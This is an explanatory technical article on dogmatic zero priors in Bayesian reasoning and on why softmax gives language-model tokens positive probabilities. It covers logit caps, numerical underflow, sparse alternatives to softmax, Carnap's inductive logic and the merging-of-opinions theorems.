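# Softmax outputs and dogmatic zero probabilities in language models

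## Zero priors, and how a language model produces probabilities

In Bayesian statistics and epistemology, a reasoner assigns each claim a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which philosophers call a credence, and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The credence a reasoner has before seeing the evidence is the prior. If a reasoner's prior for a claim is exactly zero, their credence will stay at zero after any amount of ordinary evidence, even if the claim is true. A prior of zero for something possible is therefore called a dogmatic zero.

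Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also work with probabilities. At each step, a model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Softmax, the function that performs the last part of this computation, gives every piece a probability above zero. How much this protects against dogmatic zeros depends on what they are probabilities of.

### Why a prior of zero stays at zero

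Bayes' rule gives the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. If P(H) is zero and P(E) is above zero, the posterior, P(H | E), is zero however strong the evidence is, because the rule multiplies P(E | H) by P(H).

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads many times in a row. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 on each toss. Two people watch the tosses. One started with a prior of one in a million that the coin has two heads, and the other started with a prior of zero.

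| Heads in a row | Credence in "two heads", prior of one in a million | Credence in "two heads", prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 51% | 0 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 0 |

Twenty tosses bring the first person from near-certain disbelief to slightly better than even odds, while the second person's probability stays at zero no matter how many tosses follow. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that prior odds of 0 to 1 remain 0 to 1 when multiplied by any finite factor. On a logarithmic scale those odds lie at minus infinity, and each piece of evidence adds only a finite amount.

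### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley named the standard advice against zero priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". That probability can be as small as one in a million, but if it is zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change the reasoner's mind.

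Philosophers discuss a stricter, related rule called regularity, under which everything possible must have a probability above zero. They disagree about which sense of "possible" to use. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, distinguishes versions based on logical possibility, on metaphysical possibility (David Lewis's version), and on what the reasoner's own knowledge or beliefs leave open. The broad versions forbid people to be certain that they exist, because their existence is not logically necessary.

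There are two main arguments for regularity. The first is that credence should match the strength of the evidence, so complete certainty should require incontrovertible evidence, and nobody has incontrovertible evidence against a claim that might be true. The second is that a reasoner who starts by giving a claim zero probability has ruled it out before learning anything, which Lewis called a stubborn refusal to believe, whatever the evidence.

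Pruss (2021) pointed out in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity* that the argument about learning supports a stronger requirement than regularity. If the objection to a zero prior is that nobody could ever confirm the theory of relativity, then a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ may be nearly as bad, because people have finite time and can distinguish only finitely many observations. A hypothesis H and evidence E together can be no more probable than H alone, so P(H | E) is at most P(H) / P(E). Raising a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to one half therefore requires evidence that had a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

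Pruss's particular number is debatable. In the coin example, 333 heads in a row would raise the probability of the two-headed hypothesis from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to more than one half, and anyone can toss a coin 333 times. Repeated measurements in physics are less conclusive, since one faulty instrument could account for a long run of results. But for any limit on the evidence people can gather, some positive priors are so small that no evidence within that limit could make the hypothesis probable. Regularity permits such priors, although in practice they work like zeros.

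### The objection from infinite cases

The main objection to regularity comes from cases with infinitely many outcomes. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. The probability of that is at most 1/2 (the first toss), at most 1/4 (the first two), and at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. Zero is the only non-negative real number small enough, so a possible outcome can have probability zero without any error in reasoning.

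Lewis and Brian Skyrms answered that such outcomes should have infinitesimal probabilities, numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson then used the coin to argue that infinitesimals do not help. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onward does. The first event requires one more head than the second, so x = y/2. Williamson held that the two events must also have equal probability, because both are endless runs of heads from the same fair coin. Then x equals half of itself, so it must be zero. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, replied that the two events do not have the same structure, and that a repaired version of the argument fails as well.

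Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, proposed instead to keep ordinary real numbers, allow possible things to have credence zero, and use a separate set to record which possibilities the reasoner has not ruled out. Easwaran also disputed the argument about learning. The proof that a zero credence stays at zero assumes that the evidence has positive probability, but several respectable theories of conditional probability allow a reasoner to learn something that had credence zero, and such evidence can raise another credence from zero. Easwaran argued that if nobody can ever learn such things, keeping them at zero is hardly stubborn.

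That last step is convincing for an endless run of heads, but much less so for a scientific theory. As Pruss notes, nobody observes relativity itself, only instrument readings, and those readings have positive probability and ought to count in the theory's favour.

None of this applies to the probabilities that a language model gives to the next piece of text, because the model chooses from a finite list. Even a hundred thousand options can each have a positive probability without infinitesimals. But it can apply to hypotheses about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1. Their credence that the bias lies in an interval equals the interval's length, so their credence that the coin is exactly fair is zero, and this doesn't seem incoherent.

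### Priors for machines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed epistemology, including the choice of prior, among the design choices for a superintelligent AI. He warned that a machine with a zero prior for an infinite universe would reject every theory implying one, whatever the astronomical evidence. Positive priors do not remove every such problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a prior for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, that gives some weight to every computable environment and still locks the agent into an arbitrary course of action. Under that prior, the agent expects zero reward forever if it deviates, so it follows the prescribed course unless it expects very little reward from that course, and it never gathers the evidence that would correct its expectation about deviating.

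Engineers had already met dogmatic zeros in speech recognition, where the language model served as a Bayesian prior, as *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* explains. The recogniser looked for the sentence with the highest product of its prior probability and the probability of the recorded sound given that sentence. The usual prior was an n-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting short sequences of words in a body of text. Many valid sequences never occur in that text. Raw counts would give them probability zero, and the system could never choose a sentence containing one, however clear the recording. Engineers addressed this with smoothing, which *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) describes as giving these rare transitions meaningful values, as close to the truth as possible.

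### From logits to text

Modern language models get positive probabilities from their output formula. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. Softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

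probability of token i = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit V)]

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 2 and −3. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.05, and the probabilities come to about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. The token with the negative score still has a small share.

The system then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. Operators usually adjust the probabilities before sampling. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, and values below 1 shrink the small probabilities. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total p and sets the probabilities of the rest to exactly zero.

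### Four things with a probability

The word "probability" can now attach to four different things, and Lindley's cheese is a convenient way to keep them apart.

After the words "The moon is made of green", a good model of English should give a high next-token probability to "cheese", because the phrase is proverbial. This probability measures how likely the text is to continue that way. It is conditional on all the earlier text, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) stresses in its definition, so it can change completely if the earlier text is a geology lecture.

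A string of text also has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the string a probability of 0.36. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a standard method that uses the product over an answer's tokens to measure the model's confidence in the answer. But long strings usually have tiny probabilities, even when their content is true. A passage of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

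The hypothesis that the moon is made of cheese is neither a token nor a string. Many strings in every language state it, and the same words also appear in jokes and denials ("nobody believes that the moon is made of green cheese"). Adding up the probabilities of strings that contain the claim would therefore not give a credence in it.

A model can also write down a probability, such as "0%" when asked how likely the cheese hypothesis is. This stated probability consists of tokens like any other output, so softmax does not prevent a model from declaring something impossible. In *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, the model writes "Confidence:" and then one of 101 tokens from 0 to 100, and softmax gives each of them a probability. A model could put 70% on the token "0" and spread the remaining 30% over the others. Every token would then have a positive probability, but the model would still answer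 zero most often.

Researchers use both token probabilities and stated probabilities to estimate a model's confidence, but the two do not reliably agree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews comparisons of their calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. One earlier study favoured stated probabilities, while another favoured token probabilities for less common questions. The paper itself finds that which is better calibrated can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

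It is unclear whether language models have credences to measure. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that they do but find the present evidence inconclusive. Even if models have credences, they add, the usual experimental techniques may fail to track them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, question whether training on text alone produces beliefs, because it rewards a model for matching the text, true or false, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. They argue that later training which rewards truthful answers can turn some internal states into beliefs, and they propose an account of credence based directly on next-token probabilities.

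If an account of that kind is right, positive token probabilities might almost automatically give a model positive credences. If credences are something else, or if the model has none, a positive probability for the word "cheese" doesn't show that the model gives any credence to the moon being made of cheese. Softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability. Does the same hold for hypotheses, so that enough evidence could bring a model to accept any of them?

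## What the softmax formula guarantees

Softmax cannot output a zero, because the exponential of a finite logit is always positive, whether the logit is −5 or −5,000. Softmax divides each token's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary, which is positive and finite, so every token's probability is positive.

The guarantee extends to every finite string, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (the chain rule), and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. This includes complete texts, since the marker that ends a text is also a token. "The moon is made of green cheese" has a positive probability, and so do the same words in reverse and a page of random punctuation. An infinite sequence can have probability zero, because a product of infinitely many positive numbers below 1 can be zero.

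Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, state that the guarantee requires finite logits, no masked tokens, and a finite text that follows the generation rules, which may limit its length. The vocabulary also matters, because a model can only write what its tokens can spell. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of open models, describes a vocabulary with byte-level encodings, which let the model spell characters that have no token of their own.

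### The smallest possible probability

A positive probability can still be extremely small. It has a minimum if the logits have limits. Suppose every logit lies between −c and c, and the vocabulary has V tokens. The exponential of any logit is then at least e^(−c). The sum has V terms, each at most e^c, so it is at most V × e^c. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator gives a lower bound:

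probability of any token ≥ e^(−c) / (V × e^c) = e^(−2c) / V

Gemma 2 meets this condition. It passes each final logit through a "soft cap":

capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. With c = 30, a logit of 10 becomes about 9.6, and a logit of 100 becomes about 29.9. For a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, no token's probability can then fall below e^(−60) / 256,128, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³².

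If a token's probability stayed at that minimum, a machine drawing a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 70,000 of ever drawing it. Evidence could still overcome a prior that small. In the earlier coin example, 105 heads in a row would raise the probability of the two-headed hypothesis from 3.4 × 10⁻³² to above 50%.

Some current open models also cap their logits. Gemma 4 models keep the cap of 30, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so the minimum is almost the same. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model with a tighter limit:

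capped logit = 23 × sigmoid((logit + 5) / 7.5)

The sigmoid function outputs values between 0 and 1, so these logits lie between 0 and 23. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the lower bound on a token's probability depends on the widest possible gap, which is 23 here and 60 in Gemma 2. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a gap of 23 would give a minimum probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

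Many models have no cap, and Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* documentation lists the cap as optional, with no default value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares Gemma 2 with uncapped models and also removes Gemma 2's cap without changing its trained weights. Anyone with the weights can therefore remove the minimum probability without retraining.

Engineers cap output logits to keep training stable, since the logits can otherwise grow very large. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports Gemma 3-style training runs with and without a final cap. In the runs without the cap, a different method of updating the output layer also restrained logit growth. The minimum probability that a cap creates is thus a by-product of one way to control that growth.

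A model that doesn't cap its logits usually has a minimum probability too, though a less definite one. Each logit is typically the dot product of a vector representing the text so far and a vector stored for the token. Most current models rescale the first vector to keep its length within limits, so the logits cannot exceed some maximum size while the weights stay fixed. Further training can raise that maximum, which would lower the minimum probability.

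### Log loss and the zero-frequency problem

Training also discourages zero probabilities. The usual measure of error is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and one in a million gives 13.8. Gemma 2's minimum probability gives about 72. A probability of zero gives an infinite loss, so one such token makes the average loss over a text infinite, however well the model predicted the other tokens.

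The n-gram models of early speech recognition had this difficulty, known as the zero-frequency problem. Suppose the vocabulary has five words, and "green" occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "tea" six times, "light" three times and "grass" once.

| Word after "green" | Count | Probability from raw counts | Probability after adding one to each count |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 6 | 60% | 46.7% |
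| light | 3 | 30% | 26.7% |
| grass | 1 | 10% | 13.3% |
| cheese | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| moon | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

Probabilities taken from the raw counts give the lowest possible log loss on those ten occurrences. But the loss is infinite on any new text that contains "green cheese". Add-one smoothing removes the zeros by adding one to every count before dividing by the new total, here 15. The method goes back to Laplace's rule of succession. It also has a Bayesian justification, since updating a uniform prior over all possible sets of next-word probabilities gives the same numbers.

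Add-one smoothing gives unseen words too much probability when the vocabulary is large. With 10,000 words, the same ten observations would give "tea" a probability below 0.1%, and the 9,997 unseen words would share 99.9%. Later methods gave less probability to unseen words and favoured those common elsewhere.

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and ordinary training never changes that. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the derivative that determines these steps. When token i occurs, gradient descent pushes its logit up with strength 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability, and pushes the logit of every other token j down with strength pⱼ. So a token with a probability of one in a billion is pushed down with a strength of only a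 billionth when it is absent, and up with a strength of almost 1 when it occurs.

The downward push fades so quickly that even a token that never occurs loses its probability slowly. For example, two tokens might start with equal logits, with only one ever occurring. If training adjusts the logits directly with a step size of 1, the absent token still has a probability of about one in two million after a million steps. The actual speed varies because real networks share weights across many contexts and their training methods rescale the steps, but no finite number of finite steps can bring a logit to minus infinity.

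The two smaller Gemma 2 models were trained by distillation, which further discourages zeros. Distillation trains a model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. If the teacher gives every token a positive probability, the loss becomes infinite when the smaller model gives any token zero probability, even one that never appears in the text.

### Formulas that do produce zeros

Developers could choose a different output formula. In 2016 André Martins and Ramón Astudillo proposed sparsemax, which returns the set of probabilities closest to the logits in ordinary geometric distance. To compute it, one subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

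sparsemax probability of token i = max(logit i − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the results add up to 1. In 2019 Ben Peters, Vlad Niculae and Martins introduced entmax, a family of formulas with an adjustable number α. Setting α to 1 gives softmax, and 2 gives sparsemax. Every value above 1 allows exact zeros. At α = 1.5, for example, the probability is the square of max(logit/2 − τ, 0).

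| Logit | Softmax | Entmax (α = 1.5) | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 64% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 36% | 30% |
| −1 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 |

Log loss does not suit these formulas, because it becomes infinite whenever a token with probability zero occurs. Their inventors proposed other losses that stay finite. With the sparsemax loss, the push on the logit of the token that occurs is again 1 minus its probability, so the push is at its maximum of 1 when that probability was zero.

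Further training can correct an exact zero in a model's output, whereas Bayesian updating can't change a zero prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, so a zero remains zero. Gradient descent instead adds to the token's logit, and enough additions can lift the token above the threshold.

A positive softmax output is weak evidence that a model is open-minded, because softmax outputs are positive whether or not the model can learn from evidence. Even an untrained network with random weights gives every token and every finite string a positive probability. If such a network had Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and all its logits were equal, it would give each token a probability of about 0.0004%, whatever the preceding text.

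### Masks and rounding

A deployed system can assign tokens zero probability even with softmax. Developers sometimes mask tokens, for example to force the output into a valid data format. The software sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials exactly zero. Sampling rules such as top-p also remove tokens.

Computers can also round a very small positive number to zero, which programmers call underflow. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves a bound that shows when this happens. If a token's logit is g below the highest logit, its probability is at most e^(−g), because the denominator includes the exponential of the highest logit. The paper uses this result for choosing among sub-networks inside a model, but the bound holds for any softmax.

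| Number format | Smallest positive number | Logit gap that guarantees rounding to zero |
|---|---|---|
| float16 (16 bits) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 17 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, wider range) | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | about 93 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 104 |

These figures assume rounding to the nearest number. Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers a format can represent with zero, which lowers the limit for bfloat16 and float32 to about 87. Gemma 2's logits can't be more than 60 apart, so its probabilities stay positive in bfloat16 and float32, but many could become zero in float16.

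Software can largely avoid the problem by storing the logarithm of a probability, which equals the logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. A log probability of −200 is easy to store, although e^(−200) is too small for any of the three formats. Storing logarithms is essential for strings, because even the 200-token passage described earlier, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, would round to zero in float32. Precision can also differ within one system. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, trained a model in bfloat16 but computed the softmax for part of its loss in float32.

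Specialised hardware can round much more coarsely. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip design whose 8-bit softmax rounds down to multiples of 1/128, so any value below 1/128 becomes zero. This softmax computes attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. A zero weight excludes an earlier token from that step of the computation, but it doesn't rule out any next token.

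### The cost of never reaching zero

Some outputs, such as wrong answers to a mathematics problem, should have a probability of zero. Training a softmax model on correct answers can make wrong ones less likely, but it cannot reduce their probability to zero. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to a different correct answer or to a wrong one.

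Dhanakshirur and colleagues constructed a case in which this indifference does lasting harm. Every question has three answers, where 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. An expert chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability and never chooses 3. Training has to select either an exact copy of the expert or one of many lopsided models. On each question, a lopsided model gives 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. There is a lopsided model for every possible way of choosing which correct answer to favour on each question.

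If no question appears twice in the training data, some lopsided model happens to favour the expert's answer every time. Its log loss is 0.47 per question, compared with 0.69 for the exact copy, so minimising log loss selects a lopsided model, which answers wrongly a quarter of the time. More examples do not reliably help, because however many there are, the set of possible questions can be large enough to leave a substantial chance that none repeats.

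This proof concerns log loss rather than softmax, and the exact copy that training should have selected contains a zero that softmax could only approximate. The proposed remedy is to penalise a model for the number of answers to which it gives any probability. That number never changes in a softmax model, so the researchers instead penalised entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Their theorem supporting the penalty does not strictly cover softmax models either, because it assumes that the expert is one of the candidate models and never errs, whereas every softmax model gives wrong answers some probability.

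The penalty did improve accuracy in experiments. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K, each with one worked solution. Accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 49% with ordinary log loss to 58% with the strongest penalty. On harder competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42% to 47%. On programming problems, the smaller model improved from 53% to 57% with a moderate penalty, but stronger penalties erased most of that gain.

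When the researchers removed the worked solutions and trained on final answers alone, the gains largely disappeared. This fits their explanation, since the penalty should matter most when an answer can be reached in several correct ways. The main tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a model without the penalty could not have scored lower by sampling improbable tokens. The penalty must have changed which tokens ranked first, while the wrong answers still had positive probabilities.

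## Why positive probabilities on all text do not make a prior open-minded

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "heads" and "tails", and gives them equal logits whatever the earlier text. Softmax turns equal logits into probabilities of one half, so every sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which is above zero. Now give the model a record of 100 heads in a row. Its probability for another head is

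P(101 heads) / P(100 heads) = (1/2)¹⁰¹ / (1/2)¹⁰⁰ = 1/2

This calculation obeys Bayes' rule, yet the 100 heads have made no difference. The model behaves like someone who is certain that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, and who therefore sees 100 heads in a row as a very rare coincidence.

Laplace's rule of succession, the source of add-one smoothing, does learn. After h heads and t tails, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1) / (h + t + 2), which is 101/102, or about 99%, after 100 heads and no tails. A softmax model reproduces this rule exactly if its logit for heads exceeds its logit for tails by ln[(h + 1) / (t + 1)], or about 4.6 in this example. Both predictors then use the same output formula and give every finite sequence a positive probability. They differ only in whether their logits depend on earlier tosses.

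Log loss measures how much worse a model predicts when it doesn't respond to the data. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, someone who knows this has an average log loss of 0.47 bits per toss (using base-2 logarithms). The equal-logit model loses exactly 1 bit per toss, and this gap of about 0.53 bits never shrinks. The extra loss adds up to about 531 bits after 1,000 tosses and 531,000 after a million.

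The extra loss of Laplace's rule grows far more slowly. Let C(n, h) be the number of sequences of n tosses that contain h heads. Laplace's rule gives each such sequence a probability of 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)]. A coin with a fixed bias also makes these sequences equally probable, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no bias can give any of them a probability above 1 / C(n, h). Laplace's rule therefore loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than the bias that fits best in hindsight. This limit is about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 after a million.

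### Carnap's case against the uniform measure

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed the same counterexample in the 1940s while developing an inductive logic, a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He began with complete descriptions of a finite universe, which he called state-descriptions. For a coin tossed four times, these are the 16 possible sequences. Carnap required measures to give each state-description a positive probability, and he called measures that do so "regular".

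Carnap thought this condition achieved little. In *On Inductive Logic*, he called the theory of regular measures alone "quite useless for application", since it leaves almost every probability undetermined except in special cases where the value is 0 or 1. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he described a theory that holds for all regular measures as "very weak" and set out to narrow the class of measures.

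His next requirement was symmetry. The probability of a sequence may depend on how many heads it contains, but not on which tosses land heads. This still allows the uniform measure, which gives every state-description the same probability, as the equal-logit model does. The uniform measure looks natural because, before any experience, there seems to be no reason to think any state-description more probable than another. Carnap believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein meant this measure in the *Tractatus*.

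Carnap rejected the uniform measure with an example in which someone has observed 100 of 101 individuals. The measure gives a probability of 1/2 that the last one has a certain property, whether 100, 50, or none of the others had it. Adopting it, he wrote, would mean adopting the principle of never letting past experience influence expectations.

His own proposal, c\*, first divides the probability equally among the possible numbers of heads. It then divides each share equally among the sequences with that number of heads.

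| Heads in four tosses | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence, uniform measure | Probability of each sequence, c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

After three heads, two sequences remain. Under c\*, four heads have a probability of 1/5 and three heads followed by a tail have 1/20, so the odds on a fourth head are 4 to 1, or 80%, as Laplace's rule gives. The uniform measure still gives 50%.

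The measure c\* allows learning from experience because it favours orderly sequences from the start. Carnap did not think it was the only acceptable choice, and he later described a range of measures with a parameter, λ, that sets how quickly predictions approach the observed frequency. The probabilities also depend on how the world is described. If a language has three basic yes-or-no properties, c\* gives an unobserved individual a probability of 1/8 of having all three, whereas Laplace started from 1/2 for any property. All of these measures are regular, so regularity does not determine which one to choose.

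### Hypotheses about endless sequences

"This coin always lands heads" is a claim about an endless sequence. Its probability is the limit of the probability of n heads in a row as n grows. Let eₙ be the probability of tails on toss n when all earlier tosses were heads. Then

P(always heads) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃) × …

If the error never falls below some fixed positive number e, the probability of n heads is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which tends to zero. In general, if every error is below 1, the product is positive only when the errors have a finite sum.

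Errors of 1/n² from the second toss onward shrink fast enough to keep the product of the factors above zero. Each factor is (n − 1)(n + 1) / n², and most terms cancel in the product, leaving (n + 1) / (2n) after n tosses, which approaches 1/2. The table compares four predictors, assuming that the first toss landed heads.

| Probability of tails on toss n, after only heads | Tosses 2 to 100 all heads | Tosses 2 to 10,000 all heads | All later tosses heads |
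|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (equal logits) | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ | 0 |
| 0.001 (fixed error) | 0.91 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) (Laplace's rule) | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 1/n² | 0.505 | 0.50005 | 0.5 |

As a run of heads gets longer, Laplace's rule gives the next head a probability that approaches 1, but the probabilities it gives to tails along the way add up to infinity. It therefore gives "always heads" a probability of zero, which remains zero even after a million heads.

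Models with capped logits have a fixed minimum error on each token. Gemma 2's cap keeps every token's probability at or below about 1 − 2 × 10⁻²¹, so its formula gives every endless text a probability of zero. This hardly matters in practice. If the model gave each token of a predictable text that maximum probability and processed a billion tokens per second, the probability of the whole text would take nearly 10,000 years to fall below one half.

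Carnap's c\* has the same problem with scientific laws. In its simplest case, after s observations without an exception in a universe of N individuals, the probability that the law holds for all of them is (s + 1) / (N + 1). After 100 white swans, "all swans are white" has a probability of about 10% if there are 1,000 swans in total, about 0.01% if there are a million, and zero if there are infinitely many.

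Carnap replied that people who rely on a law seldom need it to hold everywhere in space and time. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable is betting only that this bridge will obey it, or perhaps that every bridge built in the next thousand years will. Carnap therefore measured the reliability of a law by the probability that the next case obeys it, which he called instance confirmation. This probability can approach 1 while the probability of the law stays at zero. Under Laplace's rule, for example, a million cases without an exception give a probability of 99.9% that the next thousand will also obey the law. Carnap added that a scientist can prefer whichever of two rival laws has the higher instance confirmation, even if both laws have probability zero.

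This is a good answer for anyone who only wants predictions, and a language model is trained to predict the next token. It is less satisfactory for a physicist who wants to know whether a law is true. Jaakko Hintikka and others later devised systems that give laws a positive probability even in an infinite universe.

A simple version for the coin puts half of the prior on "always heads", even though that law covers infinitely many future tosses, and the other half on Laplace's rule. After n heads, the credence in "always heads" is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 99% after 100 heads. The first tail refutes the law, and the predictions then follow Laplace's rule.

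### Absolute continuity and the merging of opinions

Mathematicians have worked out which priors do guarantee learning. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, collects their results. Let P be the process that generates the data, and Q the learner's probabilities. The weakest condition concerns finite strings:

if Q(x) = 0, then P(x) = 0, for every finite string x

Softmax automatically gives all text positive probability. Leike calls this condition extremely weak, but a learner that doesn't satisfy it might see data to which it had given probability zero, and Bayes' rule would then be undefined.

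Absolute continuity extends the requirement to hypotheses about the whole endless sequence. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set A of endless sequences, namely those in which it is true. The condition is

if Q(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0, for every such set A

So the learner must not give zero probability to anything that has a positive chance of happening.

The equal-logit model violates this condition when the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Let A be the set of sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is 90%. By the law of large numbers, the coin produces a sequence in A with probability 1. Under the equal-logit model, the same law implies that the long-run frequency is 50% with probability 1, so A has probability zero. The model therefore assigns a dogmatic zero to A even though it assigns a positive probability to every finite string.

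In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that absolute continuity is enough for a strong kind of learning. With probability 1 under P,

the largest value of |Q(A | x₁ … xₙ) − P(A | x₁ … xₙ)| over all sets A tends to 0 as n grows

Here x₁ … xₙ are the first n observations. The learner's probabilities approach the true ones for every hypothesis at once, including hypotheses about the infinitely distant future. This is called the merging of opinions, because two people whose priors agree about which sets have probability zero also come to agree with each other.

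Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994. The proof is simple for a learner that gives every finite string a positive probability. If absolute continuity fails, some set A has Q(A) = 0 but P(A) > 0. Bayes' rule then keeps the learner's probability of A at zero, whatever the data. But if the sequence lies in A, the true probability of A given the data tends to 1, so the learner's probabilities never merge with the true ones.

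Even Laplace's rule fails this strict standard, because its uniform prior assigns zero probability to a bias of exactly 90%. Its predictions for the next toss of such a coin still converge on 90%. Leike calls agreement about the next few observations weak merging, and reports that no learner can merge in the strong sense with every possible bias.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 about independent repetitions of an experiment with finitely many outcomes. A prior is practically certain to converge on the true chances if, and only if, it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. Giving the exact chances zero probability is therefore harmless if the prior meets this condition. The equal-logit model fails because it also gives zero probability to the whole range of biases around 90%.

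Freedman's result does not extend to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. According to Belot, typical priors in that setting fail to converge on the truth for typical hypotheses. The result doesn't cover language models either, even though their vocabulary is finite, because the tokens of a text are not independent draws with fixed chances.

### A grain of truth

A stronger condition than absolute continuity gives a definite limit on the cost of learning. Kalai and Lehrer used it in 1993 to study players who learn to predict one another in a repeated game, and it became known as a grain of truth. There must be a fixed number w above zero such that

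Q(x) ≥ w × P(x), for every finite string x

The learner can meet this condition by giving the true process P a prior weight of w and dividing the rest among other hypotheses. The learner's probability for any string is then a weighted average that includes w × P(x), and the other terms cannot be negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ Q(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w)

The left side is the learner's total loss on the string, and −log₂ P(x) is the loss of someone who knew the process from the start. The learner therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) more bits in total, however long the text is. This limit is about 20 bits for a prior weight of one in a million and about 332 bits for a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The equal-logit model's extra loss exceeds 332 bits after about 625 tosses of the 90% coin.

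The number w must be the same for strings of every length. The equal-logit model gives every string a positive fraction of its true probability, but on typical strings from the 90% coin that fraction halves about every two tosses, so no single w works for every length.

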